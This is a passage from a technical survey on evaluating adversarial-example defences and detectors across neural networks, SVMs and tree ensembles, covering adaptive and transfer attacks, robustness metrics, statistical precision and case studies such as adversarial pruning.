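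The choice of attack can still have a large effect on results, as a more recent detector shows. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) detect adversarial images by looking for unusual changes between a network's hidden layers. Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was 99.99%. The AUC is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher detection score than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. Yun and colleagues then attacked the system in several ways at an L∞ budget of 8/255, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images. The table gives robust accuracy among images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

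| Attack | What the attack used | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA, 1,000 queries | Classifier's output only | 97.62% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | Gradients of classifier and detector | 33.70% |
| PGD on a joint loss, λ = 0.25 | Gradients of classifier and detector | 23.39% |
| PGD on a joint loss, λ = 1 | Gradients of classifier and detector | 20.72% |

The query attack SimBA reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 5.54%, but it failed against the full system because it was not designed to evade the detector. Yun and colleagues used BPDA for the parts of their detector that block gradients. They acknowledge that stronger attacks remain to be tried, so even 20.72% may be too high.

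All these defences protected neural networks, and Yun's detector cannot protect an SVM or a forest because it needs hidden layers. The results on neural networks don't directly show how much an adaptive attack would reduce the gain on SVMs or forests, but they are a good reason not to trust a gain measured without an adaptive attack.

### Does the claimed result imply something too good?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a system of classifier and detector withstands every perturbation up to ε. The new classifier withstands perturbations up to ε/2, and it works as follows:

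1. It receives an input x̃, which an attacker has made by moving a clean input x by at most ε/2.
2. It searches every point within ε/2 of x̃ for one that the detector accepts.
3. It returns the original classifier's label for that point.

The clean input x is within ε/2 of x̃, so if the detector accepts x, the search will find an accepted point. That point is within ε of x, and by assumption the system never accepts a wrongly labelled point that close, so the label must be correct.

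The search would take far too long to run on images, so nobody can use this classifier, but it provides a check on published claims. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far more robust than any known, the detector was probably tested against a weak attack. Tramèr applied this check to more than a dozen published detectors, and most failed.

The SimBA result above would fail too. If the true robust accuracy at 8/255 were 97.62%, and the detector rejected 5% of clean images, the slow classifier would be right at 4/255 on at least 97.62 − 5 = 92.62% of the images that the network originally labelled correctly. That would be extraordinary for a network with no robustness training, and the joint attacks confirm that the true figure is far lower.

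The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the check also applies to SVMs and forests. The check can only raise suspicion, and a result that passes may still come from a weak attack.

### Adversarial examples made on one family and used on another

An attacker who can't reach a model directly can make adversarial examples on another model and hope they transfer. Evaluators often do the same when a family of classifiers is awkward to attack, especially with trees.

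In 2016, Papernot and colleagues systematically tested whether adversarial examples made on one kind of classifier also fool other kinds. They trained a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST. They made adversarial examples against each model and tested them on all five, and on an ensemble that took a majority vote of the five. The results form a matrix with a row for each model they attacked and a column for each model that labelled the examples.

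Transfer was strong but uneven. Examples made on logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time, the decision tree 87.42% and the majority vote 44.14%. Depending on the source model, error rates ranged from 47.20% to 89.29% for the tree, the easiest target overall, and from 0.82% to 38.27% for the network, the hardest.

Those figures make the network look robust, but the range includes one-step examples made on the network itself, and even these fooled it at most 38.27% of the time. In a separate experiment with a slightly larger budget, the same attack fooled the networks it was made on almost every time. The rows are also hard to compare because the perturbations differed in size. Those made on the tree had an average L1 size of 1.05%, against 11.5% for those made on the network, logistic regression and the SVM, so the weaker transfer of the tree's perturbations may only reflect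 their size. The SVM was linear, so the matrix provides no direct evidence about kernel SVMs.

### Why some examples transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, filled that gap by including RBF-kernel SVMs and random forests. They also derived a simple formula for how much damage a transferred example does. For a small L2 budget ε, it raises the target's loss by about

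ε · ‖∇L‖₂ · cos θ,

where ∇L is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. A direct attack has cos θ = 1. If the target's gradient is (3, 4), the surrogate's is (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, a direct attack raises the loss by 0.5 and a transferred one by 0.3.

A transfer attack can fail because the target's loss changes slowly as the input changes, or because the surrogate's and target's gradients point in different directions. Only the first reason concerns the target's robustness. An attack can also fail when the surrogate's loss varies a lot with the sample of data used to train it, because the attack may then exploit a quirk that the target does not share.

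The classifiers in the experiments separated 8s from 9s in MNIST, and the surrogate and the target were trained on different images. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates generally produced adversarial examples that transferred better, even with only a fifth of the training data. Among RBF-kernel SVMs, for example, a penalty of C = 1 gave a better surrogate than C = 100. An evaluator should therefore not assume that the most accurate surrogate is the best one.

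The formula doesn't work for forests, because their gradient is zero and so the predicted damage is zero. Yet adversarial examples made on most of the other models fooled them at small budgets. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that split on a pixel at 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's prediction. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross such a split in many trees at once.

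The forests were much more robust on Android malware, where the attack could add only a limited number of yes/no features and so was unlikely to affect all the trees. How robust forests look against transferred attacks can therefore depend on the norm and the data.

### Fifteen intrusion detectors and one surrogate

Alatawi (September 2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used a single surrogate for a much wider comparison. Alatawi trained fifteen models on network traffic from NF-UQ-NIDS, a collection that combines several intrusion datasets. One of them, a feed-forward neural network, also served as the surrogate for eight attacks, which altered malicious records so that the network would label them normal. All fifteen models then classified the same altered records.

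The study reports the share of malicious traffic that each model caught on 230,879 unaltered records, and on those records combined with 205,224 altered ones. These two figures are enough to calculate the share of altered records caught to within about two percentage points.

| Model | Unaltered records caught | Mixture caught | Altered records caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network (the surrogate) | 92% | 57% | 18% |
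| Second neural network | 91% | 80% | 68% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% | 29% |
| Decision tree | 97% | 69% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 74% | 48% |
| LightGBM | 98% | 87% | 75% |

The same calculation gives an average attack success rate of about 56% across all fifteen models. The paper's results section gives the same average, but its abstract gives 41%.

The attacks had direct access to the surrogate network, which caught 18% of the altered records, while the second network caught 68%. A direct attack on the second network might well lower its detection rate to a similar level. The same doubt applies to LightGBM's 75%, because nobody attacked it directly either. The forest's 29% is more informative, since the altered records fooled it. The study included a linear SVM but no kernel SVM.

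Alatawi also trained a defence, an ensemble of LightGBM models with a separate class for adversarial records. It reduced the attacks' average success rate to 3%. ZOO still succeeded 27% of the time, while the other seven attacks never did. The ensemble had trained on examples from the same surrogate and the same eight attacks used to test it. A further classifier identified the attack behind each record with 97% accuracy, so each attack evidently leaves recognisable traces. The defence may have learned those traces, and the study did not test it against an attacker who tried to avoid them.

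### Surrogates that learn from the defence

A surrogate becomes more dangerous if the attacker trains it on labels from the target. Papernot and colleagues began with 100 images, used the target to label them and trained a surrogate on the result. They then moved each image a short distance in a direction the surrogate was sensitive to, queried the target for labels again and retrained the surrogate. Using only some of the images in later rounds cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

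Network surrogates trained this way agreed with the target on 77% to 83% of test images for four of the five families, but on only 48% for the decision tree. This poor match may make surrogate attacks weaker against trees. An evaluator should report the agreement rate for every family and try a tree-based surrogate where it is low.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues used trained surrogates to test nine published defences. Some surrogates learned from the original training labels, and others from the defended system's labels for the same data, so that they imitated the defence as well as the classifier. They attacked each surrogate with six gradient methods, at L∞ budgets of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, and compared the defended system with an undefended network.

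On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points when the surrogate had learned from the defence. The exceptions were:

- **Buffer Zones**, on both datasets. It applies a different secret transformation for each of several networks and rejects an input unless all of them agree. The eight-network version gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 under the attack that worked best without a defence, but lost 17 points of clean accuracy.
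- **The Odds Are Odd**, on CIFAR-10 only. It adds noise to copies of an image and tests how the logits change. It gained 31.9 points under the same attack, but on Fashion-MNIST its average gain was only about 2 points.
- **Barrage of Random Transforms**, on Fashion-MNIST only. It applies randomly chosen image transformations and needs a retrained network. The version with six types of transformation lost 15 points of clean accuracy.

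Training the surrogate on the defence's labels usually made the attack stronger. For seven of the defences, it raised the success rate by at least 20 points compared with training on the original labels. The eight-network version of Buffer Zones was the exception. When it rejects an image, the attacker gets no class label, so the surrogate has less training data. Some of the defence's large gain may therefore come from a weakened attack. An adaptive attack that included the rejection rule would be a better test.

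All nine defences protected convolutional networks, but an evaluator can apply the study's design to other families by training surrogates on the outputs of a defended SVM or forest.

### Detectors can miss examples from other models

Transferred examples usually fool the classifier less often than direct attacks, but they can be harder to detect. In *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained three existing detectors on adversarial images made using a ResNet-18 network, then tested them on images made using other networks. The table gives each detector's average AUC on CIFAR-10.

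| Source of the adversarial images | LID | Mahalanobis | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protected network | 76.75% | 87.67% | 89.02% |
| Another ordinary network | 71.19% | 80.32% | 79.69% |
| An adversarially trained network | 57.32% | 60.40% | 57.98% |
| Two adversarially trained networks together | 50.89% | 48.39% | 54.78% |

For images made on two adversarially trained networks together, the detectors did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues blame the detectors' reliance on the protected network, which supplies both their training examples and the hidden-layer values they measure. Their own detector relies less on the classifier and measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs the image, but it also weakened when the source of the examples changed, from about 92% to 67% on images from a single adversarially trained network.

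Anyone who repeats this test should count missed examples only if they also fool the protected model, because failing to reject an image does no harm if the classifier still labels it correctly.

### Using one shared set of examples

An advantage of a shared set of transferred examples over separate attacks is that every model receives the same inputs. If the defence is a filter or detector that does not depend on the classifier, its output is also the same for every family. Any difference in gain must then come from how the classifiers respond, and the evaluator can examine individual inputs to find out why they differ.

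The set can also show that an adaptive attack has failed. If transferred examples within the same budget fool a defended model more often than the adaptive attack does, the adaptive attack has missed some adversarial examples.

However, a low transfer rate does not show that a model is robust. Suppose one classifier uses only the sign of the first feature and another uses only the sign of the second. At the input (0.1, 0.1), both have a robustness radius of 0.1. An attack on the first classifier moves the input to (−0.01, 0.1), which leaves the second classifier's label unchanged. The transfer rate is zero, although the two models are equally easy to fool. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also notes that a model can be vulnerable even if transferred examples do not fool it.

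To build a fair shared set, the evaluator should make examples on at least one model from each family and report the results separately for each source. *Transferability of Evasion Attacks*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML, shows how to do this with an SVM as the surrogate. The attacks should use the whole budget and aim for a confident wrong label, because examples that stop just past the surrogate's boundary often fail on other models. They should start from inputs that every undefended model labels correctly.

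An evaluation should report transfer results in a matrix of source and target models, with and without the defence, next to the results of the direct adaptive attacks. Each cell should also give the number of examples that fooled the undefended model. If only 12 of 500 did, a defence that corrects all 12 raises accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the evaluator learns very little about how it would handle attacks that the model is vulnerable to.

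## Measuring the gain and explaining differences between families

Suppose the same defence protects a neural network, a kernel SVM and a tree ensemble, all trained on the same data and attacked with the same budget. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, undefended | Robust accuracy, defended | Gain | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
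| Neural network | 95% | 5% | 45% | 40 points | 44% |
| Kernel SVM | 90% | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 33% |
| Tree ensemble | 92% | 40% | 42% | 2 points | 4% |

The defence barely improves the trees' robustness, but it could still appear to meet Vaishnavi and colleagues' requirement of "similar levels of robustness" because the defended models end up within eight points of each other.

### Three measures of benefit

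Write A for clean accuracy without the defence, R for robust accuracy without it and R_D for robust accuracy with it. Then

gain = R_D − R,

share recovered = (R_D − R)/(A − R).

The gain is the number of extra inputs per hundred that the model classifies correctly under attack when the defence is added. The share recovered is the gain divided by the accuracy lost to the attack, A − R. A model that falls from 95% to 85% under attack and returns to 90% with the defence has a gain of 5 points and recovers 50% of its loss. When the attack does little damage, the share is unreliable because a small error in the gain changes it a lot.

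Neither measure includes the accuracy lost on clean inputs. If the defence also lowers the SVM's clean accuracy from 90% to 72%, its users lose 18 points on clean inputs to gain 20 points under attack. An evaluation should therefore report clean accuracy with the defence alongside every gain.

Because R and R_D are usually upper bounds, a weak attack can make the gain look too small if it misses more adversarial examples on the undefended model, or too large if it misses more on the defended one.

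The third measure, which Yang and colleagues call the defscore, is the average perturbation distance with the defence divided by the average without it. It needs no fixed budget, but it favours models that start out fragile. On the diabetes data, a defence they tested raised the average distance from 0.035 to 0.164 for a nearest-neighbour classifier and from 0.184 to 0.409 for a random forest. The nearest-neighbour classifier has the higher defscore (4.69 against 2.22), although the forest gained more distance (0.225 against 0.129).

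An average distance can also rise while robust accuracy falls. If two inputs both have a radius of 0.2 without the defence, and radii of 0.05 and 0.55 with it, the score is 1.5, but robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 drops from 100% to 50%. It is best to report the distances and the gain at several budgets along with the score.

An average over families hides failures in the same way. In the invented example, the average gain is 21 points, which describes none of the three models well. The worst family matters most for a claim that a defence works on any classifier, so an evaluation should report it. But the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If three families all have a true gain of 10 points and each estimate has a standard error of 3.5, the lowest estimate will be about 7 on average. The figure for the worst family therefore needs an interval and, ideally, a second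 measurement on fresh inputs.

### Gains for detectors

Detectors need different metrics because they can reject an input. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it never rejects clean inputs, or useless if it rejects many of them. They recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

A detector's false-positive rate has a large effect on its robust accuracy. Under one of the joint attacks by Yun and colleagues, their detector's robust accuracy was 20.72% when it rejected 5% of clean images and 68.53% when it rejected half of them. The false-positive rate can also change which detector ranks higher. At a small budget, a rival detector, BEYOND, did better than theirs at the 5% rate (88.38% against 75.40%) but slightly worse at the 50% rate (98.81% against 99.58%). If a detector rejects more clean inputs on a forest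 than on a network, comparing its detection rates between the two means very little.

To set the threshold for a false-positive rate α, Yun and colleagues sort the scores of n clean inputs from lowest to highest and take the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 inputs and α = 1%, this is the 199th score. The evaluator should then measure the rate on other clean inputs. If the detector rejects 2 of another 200, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. With 5,000 inputs for each step and a target of 5%, Yun and colleagues measured 5.58%, with an interval from 4.98% to 6.25%.

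The detection rate also leaves out how often the attack fools the model. In another invented example, each model has 100 correctly labelled inputs. An attack fools the network on 80 of them, and the detector rejects 60 of those 80. It fools the forest on 30, of which the detector rejects 12. The attacker therefore gets a wrong label past the detector 20 times on the network and 18 times on the forest, although the detection rates of 75% and 40% make the forest look far less safe.

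Those last two figures are the joint success rates, the shares of attacks that fool both the model and the detector. The gain is the success rate without the detector minus the joint success rate, which is 60 percentage points for the network and 12 for the forest. To account for false alarms, an evaluator can count an input as robust only if it meets two conditions. The system must accept the clean version and label it correctly, and the attack must find no altered version that the system accepts but mislabels.

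### How precise a gain is

For each test input, let d be 1 if the defence turns a failure under attack into a success, −1 if it does the opposite and 0 otherwise. The gain is the average of d. If a share b of the n inputs has d = 1 and a share c has d = −1, the standard error of the gain is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

The accuracies alone do not give b and c, so the first example needs some more invented numbers. Suppose the defence rescues 42% of inputs and spoils 2% on the network, rescues 23% and spoils 3% on the SVM, and rescues 6% and spoils 4% on the trees. With 200 test inputs, the gains and their 95% intervals are:

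- Neural network: 40 ± 7.3 points
- Kernel SVM: 20 ± 6.5 points
- Tree ensemble: 2 ± 4.4 points

The data are therefore compatible with a defence that makes the trees slightly worse. The standard error of the difference between two gains is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The network gains 20 ± 9.8 points more than the SVM. With 200 inputs, an evaluator can tell a 20-point difference from zero but not a 5-point one. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 770 inputs, and to ±2 points about 4,800.

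This calculation treats the two models' results as independent. If both models are attacked on the same inputs, it is better to subtract one model's d from the other's for each input and calculate the standard error from those differences.

The dataset has to be the unit of analysis to show whether a difference would appear on other data, because more test inputs do not show this. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* uses a bootstrap, which draws datasets at random with replacement, averages the differences between two models over the draw, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. TabPFN led XGBoost by an average of 0.020 after each of two transformations of the features. The interval ran from 0.003 to 0.041 for one transformation and from −0.014 to 0.051 for the other, so only the first lead is clearly above zero.

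The same study shows why a comparison has to subtract the starting difference. Under one kind of training-data poisoning, TabPFN led by 0.046, but it already led by 0.026 on clean data, so only 0.020 of the lead comes from the poisoning. An interval for that 0.020 requires doing the same subtraction within each dataset before bootstrapping.

With only six datasets, a bootstrap interval is rough, so a count of wins is a useful check. If two families benefited equally, one or the other would win on all six datasets about 3% of the time, and on at least five about 22% of the time.

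### Explanations and the experiments that separate them

A difference that remains after these checks can still have several causes. Each cause in the table should produce a different result when the evaluator changes one thing and measures the gains again.

| Possible explanation | Deciding experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is weak on one family | Run a stronger or exact attack on that family, with and without the defence | The difference shrinks or reverses |
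| One family has little accuracy to recover (a ceiling) | Give each family the budget at which its undefended model loses the same share of its accuracy | The shares recovered become similar |
| The data differ, or favour one family | Train every family on every dataset | The order changes with the dataset |
| The defence depends on the type of score | Rescale one model's scores without changing any label | That model's gain changes |
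| The defence depends on the shape of the boundary | Rotate the features inside the model and retrain | The trees' gain changes and the RBF-kernel SVM's does not |

It makes sense to check for a weak attack first, because its effect can look like that of any other explanation for a difference between families. In experiments by Djilani and colleagues, the STG network kept 71.5% robust accuracy on the URL data under a pure gradient attack, but 56.9% under the combined attack. Comparing networks under the gradient attack with trees under the combined attack would therefore add 14.6 points to STG's apparent advantage.

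*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to test the attack. The evaluator modifies the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the budget, then checks whether the attack finds it. For detectors, a second, inverted test requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects. This test is meant to expose attacks that ignore the detector. An adequate attack must pass both tests.

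A ceiling is easy to spot by comparing clean and robust accuracy before the defence is applied. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, a plain random forest had 85% clean accuracy and 84% robust accuracy on the Adult census data, so a defence could have raised robust accuracy by only about a point without also improving clean accuracy. In the invented example, the trees recovered only 2 of a possible 52 points, so a ceiling can't explain the small gain.

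Yadav and colleagues found that the relative robustness of classifier families seemed to depend on the dataset. On Adult, unlike on the phishing and bank marketing data, their neural network was comfortably more robust than the kernel machines, a reversal they have not yet explained. They measured accuracy only on records that satisfied the data's validity rules, so part of the difference could come from which records those were.

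The score experiment applies only to defences that use scores. For an SVM, the evaluator can change the slope in Platt scaling, as in the earlier feature-squeezing example. If the gain changes, the defence depends on the scaling as well as on the classifier.

Rotating the features works as a test of boundary shape because it affects the families differently. An RBF-kernel SVM uses only L2 distances, which a rotation preserves, so retraining it on rotated features gives the same predictions and the same L2 radii. A tree ensemble must separate the same classes with splits along new axes, so its boundary changes. The rotation should be the first step inside the model, so that the defence still receives the original features. The attack should use an L2 budget. Rotation may also change the trees' clean accuracy, and a large change would make the result harder to interpret.

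### Adversarial pruning

Adversarial pruning, which Yang and colleagues tested on several types of classifier, is a good test case for these measures. It removes training points until any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. Although this produces a new model, the method doesn't depend on the type of model, so every classifier can use the same pruned data.

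The method builds a graph with one node for each training point and links any two points of different classes that lie within 2r of each other. It then looks for the smallest set of points whose removal leaves no links. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds this set quickly. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

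In an example with one feature, the positive points are at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, and the negative points are at 0.45 and 0.80. With r = 0.1, the negative point at 0.45 is too close to the positive points at 0.30 and 0.40, and removing it resolves both conflicts. A nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary then moves from 0.425 to 0.60, and the radius at 0.40 rises from 0.025 to 0.20. However, the classifier now mislabels any input near 0.45 whose true label is negative.

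Yang and colleagues used r = 0.3 on nine two-class datasets with features scaled from 0 to 1. They compared pruning with adversarial training and, for the tree models, also with robust splitting. The table gives the median defscore over the nine datasets, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Classifier | Pruning | Adversarial training | Robust splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.59 (1.19–4.69) | 0.83 (0.61–1.05) | Not applicable |
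| Three nearest neighbours | 1.75 (1.13–3.31) | 0.88 (0.68–1.06) | Not applicable |
| Decision tree | 2.37 (1.19–4.51) | 1.11 (0.85–2.36) | 2.33 (1.09–5.86) |
| Random forest | 1.77 (1.04–3.59) | 1.03 (0.87–1.19) | 1.12 (0.92–1.92) |

All 36 scores for pruning are above 1, which is good evidence that the method increases distances for these classifiers. The effect varies more between datasets than between classifiers. The classifiers' median scores range from 1.75 to 2.59, while the forest's scores alone range from 1.04 to 3.59 across datasets. The next table gives the details for the forest.

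| Dataset | Training points removed | Clean accuracy, before and after | Average distance, before and after | Defscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 7% | 84.5%, 84.0% | 0.446, 0.465 | 1.04 |
| Cancer | 2% | 97.0%, 96.5% | 0.383, 0.481 | 1.26 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 14% | 97.0%, 94.5% | 0.250, 0.314 | 1.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 or 5 | 13% | 100%, 92.5% | 0.246, 0.346 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 or 6 | 39% | 79.0%, 75.5% | 0.188, 0.333 | 1.77 |
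| Halfmoon | 43% | 93.0%, 75.5% | 0.149, 0.271 | 1.82 |
| Covtype | 29% | 75.0%, 68.0% | 0.214, 0.456 | 2.13 |
| Diabetes | 33% | 75.5%, 66.0% | 0.184, 0.409 | 2.22 |
| Fourclass | 32% | 98.0%, 66.5% | 0.133, 0.478 | 3.59 |

The five datasets that lost more than a quarter of their points have the five highest scores. The forest's low score on the credit data looks like a ceiling effect. With r = 0.3, pruning leaves room for a boundary about 0.3 from each remaining point, and the undefended forest's average distance was already 0.446. On the same data, the single tree's average distance rose from 0.070 to 0.166, a score of 2.37.

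The clean accuracies make the high scores less impressive. On the diabetes data, a classifier that gave every input the same label had 66.0% accuracy, the same as the pruned forest. A constant classifier is perfectly robust, since no perturbation changes its label. A defence can therefore improve its defscore just by pushing a model towards the majority class.

The choice of test inputs probably raises some scores too. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, published in 2026, warns against comparing defended models on different sets of inputs, and Yang and colleagues selected inputs separately for each model. On Fourclass, the plain forest correctly classified 196 of the 200 test inputs and the pruned forest 133. If the 63 or more inputs that only the plain forest classified correctly were mostly near the boundary, leaving them out would raise the pruned forest's average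 distance even if the distances for the other inputs stayed the same.

The forest's distances also come from the approximate region-based attack, which searches around training points of another class. Pruning removes the training points closest to the boundary, so giving the attack only the pruned data may weaken it. An evaluator should let the attack use the original points as well.

With r = 0.1, the forest kept more of its accuracy on most datasets, but its scores ranged only from 0.92 to 1.36, with four of the nine below 1. The finding that pruning always helps therefore depends on a setting that removes a lot of data.

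### Why pruning might suit some boundaries better

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) proved in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* that, as the amount of training data grows, pruning followed by a nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible robust accuracy at radius r. The same holds for a kernel classifier, which takes a vote weighted by distance, if the weights fall off quickly enough and the kernel width shrinks towards zero. The Gaussian kernel meets the first condition. A kernel SVM also learns a separate weight for each stored point, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

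Histogram classifiers, which cut the space into boxes and take a vote within each, have no such guarantee. Suppose positive inputs lie between 0 and 0.25 and negative ones between 0.5 and 1. The classes are well separated, but no training point falls between 0.25 and 0.5, so a histogram with a box covering that interval gives the whole box its default label, negative. Every positive input above 0.15 is then within 0.1 of the wrong label. A nearest-neighbour classifier would put the boundary near 0.375 and be robust on both classes.

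In an experiment on the noisy half-moon data, robust accuracy after pruning approached 0.8 for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.7 for the histogram. The data and the defence were the same and the attacks on both classifiers were exact, so boundary shape is a convincing explanation for the difference. The result does not carry over directly to decision trees, which also use boxes but choose their splits from the labels. In the example above, a typical tree would split halfway between the classes.

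### Adversarial training across families

Most of the adversarial training scores below 1 came from the nearest-neighbour classifiers, which each scored below 1 on eight of nine datasets, while the tree and the forest each did so on three. A small example shows how training on adversarial examples can make a classifier less robust. If a positive point is at 0 and a negative one is at 0.5, the boundary is at 0.25 and both points have a radius of 0.25. An attack moves the positive point to 0.26 and the negative point to 0.24. If the evaluator adds both altered points with their original labels, the order becomes positive, negative, positive, negative. The boundaries are now at 0.12, 0.25 and 0.38, and both original points' radii have fallen to 0.12.

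The forest's scores, from 0.87 to 1.19, are too close to 1 to interpret individually. The study does not report the standard deviation of the distances, but if it is 60% of their mean, a ratio based on 100 inputs for each model has a 95% interval of roughly ±17%.

Rajhans and Khawarev tried a version of adversarial training for models without gradients. They ran Square Attack with a budget of 0.3 standard deviations on training records, added altered copies equal to 25% of the training set and retrained. The table gives the change in their robustness index under Square Attack, and that change as a share of the difference between clean accuracy and the original index.

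| Dataset | Model | Index before | Index after | Change | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 | +0.383 | 63% |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 | −0.049 | −24% |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | About 0.30 | About 0.37 | +0.075 | 11% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 | +0.156 | 20% |

On the phishing data, XGBoost improved greatly and the forest got slightly worse, although both are tree ensembles. With 300 test inputs, the 95% interval for the forest's change is at most about ±0.07, so its decline could be due to chance. The difference between the two changes is 0.43 ± 0.10, which is too large to be explained by the random choice of test inputs. These intervals do not cover variation between training runs, since the results come from a single run.

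The forest had only 0.21 to recover, compared with 0.61 for XGBoost, which explains part of the difference in their gains but not why the forest recovered nothing. Rajhans and Khawarev suspect that a training budget of 0.3 was too aggressive for a model that was already fairly robust. Retraining both models at smaller budgets would test this, which they recommend but have not done. The dataset also matters, since the forest gained more than XGBoost on UNSW-NB15.

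The choice of attack can even change the sign of the measured gain. With ZOO instead of Square Attack, XGBoost's index on the phishing data fell from 0.977 to 0.928 after retraining. ZOO had barely worked on the original model, so the fall probably means that the attack improved, not that the model became more fragile. The gain also depends on the attack budget. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's accuracy rose from almost zero to 32% at a budget of 0.167, but only to 7% at 0.3.

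The same paper reports that adversarial training raised a neural network's index by 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered its clean accuracy by 2% to 4%. The training used a one-step gradient attack and a budget of 0.05, so this increase does not show whether networks benefit more or less than trees.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) applied the same gradient attacks to logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer. All three improved substantially when the training and test attacks matched, and training on one gradient attack also protected against the other. However, adversarially trained logistic regression had an AUC of about 0.947 on attacked records, while the ordinary model had only 0.904 on clean ones, even though an attack should not make classification easier. A likely reason is that the perturbation's direction depends on the true label, so a retrained model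 can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Testing the retrained model against a new attack designed not to reveal the label would show how much of the gain is real.

### What generality costs

A general defence can be better than no defence and still be a poor choice for someone who knows which family their classifier belongs to. Comparing it with the best defence built for that family shows how much protection the user gives up by choosing the general one.

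Robust splitting is one such baseline. Ordinary tree training uses the split that best separates the classes. Robust splitting uses the split that still works best in roughly the worst case, when an attacker can push nearby training points to the other side. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, pruning had the higher score on six of nine datasets for single trees and on seven of nine for forests. Pruning's generality therefore doesn't seem to have been a disadvantage there. However, pruning also lowered clean accuracy, and a fair comparison would tune both methods to the same clean accuracy.

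The 2025 study of robust trees found a clearer drawback. Its general method, which adds random noise to the training data, works with any type of model. Two methods specific to trees, Groot and a fast version of robust splitting, change how the forest chooses its splits. The table gives robust accuracy for the three datasets on which all the methods produced results. The study checked robustness with the exact integer program, so a weak attack does not explain any difference.

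| Dataset | Plain forest | Noisy training data | Robust splitting | Groot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 86% | 84% | 88% | 86% |
| Ionosphere | 83% | 88% | 88% | 92% |
| German credit | 70% | 50% | 71% | 69% |

On Ionosphere, the general method gained 5 points and the best specific method gained 9. On the credit data, noise lowered robust accuracy by 20 points while raising clean accuracy from 73% to 78%. The differences on Wine are too small to be conclusive, because the test set has only about 36 inputs and each accounts for nearly 3 points of accuracy.

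The tree-specific methods made the largest difference on a fraud dataset, where robust accuracy was 10% for the plain forest, 73% with robust splitting and 76% with Groot. The study has no result for noisy training on this dataset. According to the study, a model can also look robust by mostly predicting the majority class, so the baselines should include a constant classifier.

Detectors allow a similar comparison. The OC-score of Devos and colleagues works only on tree ensembles. It records which leaf an input reaches in each tree and compares this list with the lists for correctly classified training inputs that have the same predicted label. The score is the number of trees in which the input and its closest match reach different leaves. If a new input reaches leaves (2, 1, 4, 3, 1) and the closest training input reaches (2, 1, 4, 1, 2), the score is 2. The idea is that a small adversarial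 change can send an input to a combination of leaves very different from that of any training input.

Devos and colleagues compared it with more general detectors on XGBoost, ordinary forests and Groot forests, using eight datasets:

- **ML-LOO** needs only class probabilities. It sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how much the effect on the probability varies from feature to feature. It worked well against the closest adversarial examples on XGBoost, but very badly on some datasets with either kind of forest.
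- **Ambiguity** also uses only the probability p, through the score 1 − |2p − 1|, which is high when the model is unsure. It caught the closest adversarial examples but often missed more confident ones. On one dataset, its average score was 0.017 for clean inputs, 0.68 for the closest adversarial examples and 0.008 for those with perturbations five times the median size.
- **Two anomaly detectors** ignore the model and look only at the input. They did poorly in most settings, and better on Groot forests, where an attack needs larger perturbations.

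The OC-score had the best overall results for all three kinds of ensemble, and detected more adversarial examples than the other methods at almost every false-positive rate. It took 0.02 milliseconds per input on MNIST, compared with 1.5 for ML-LOO, but was slower than ML-LOO on the larger Covtype dataset.

The attacks in this comparison did not take the detector into account. The leaf-matching attack described earlier for forests targets exactly what the OC-score measures, so the OC-score's advantage over general detectors might shrink under it. An evaluator who uses the OC-score as a baseline should therefore attack it as hard as they attack the general defence.

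## The BAARD detector reviewed step by step

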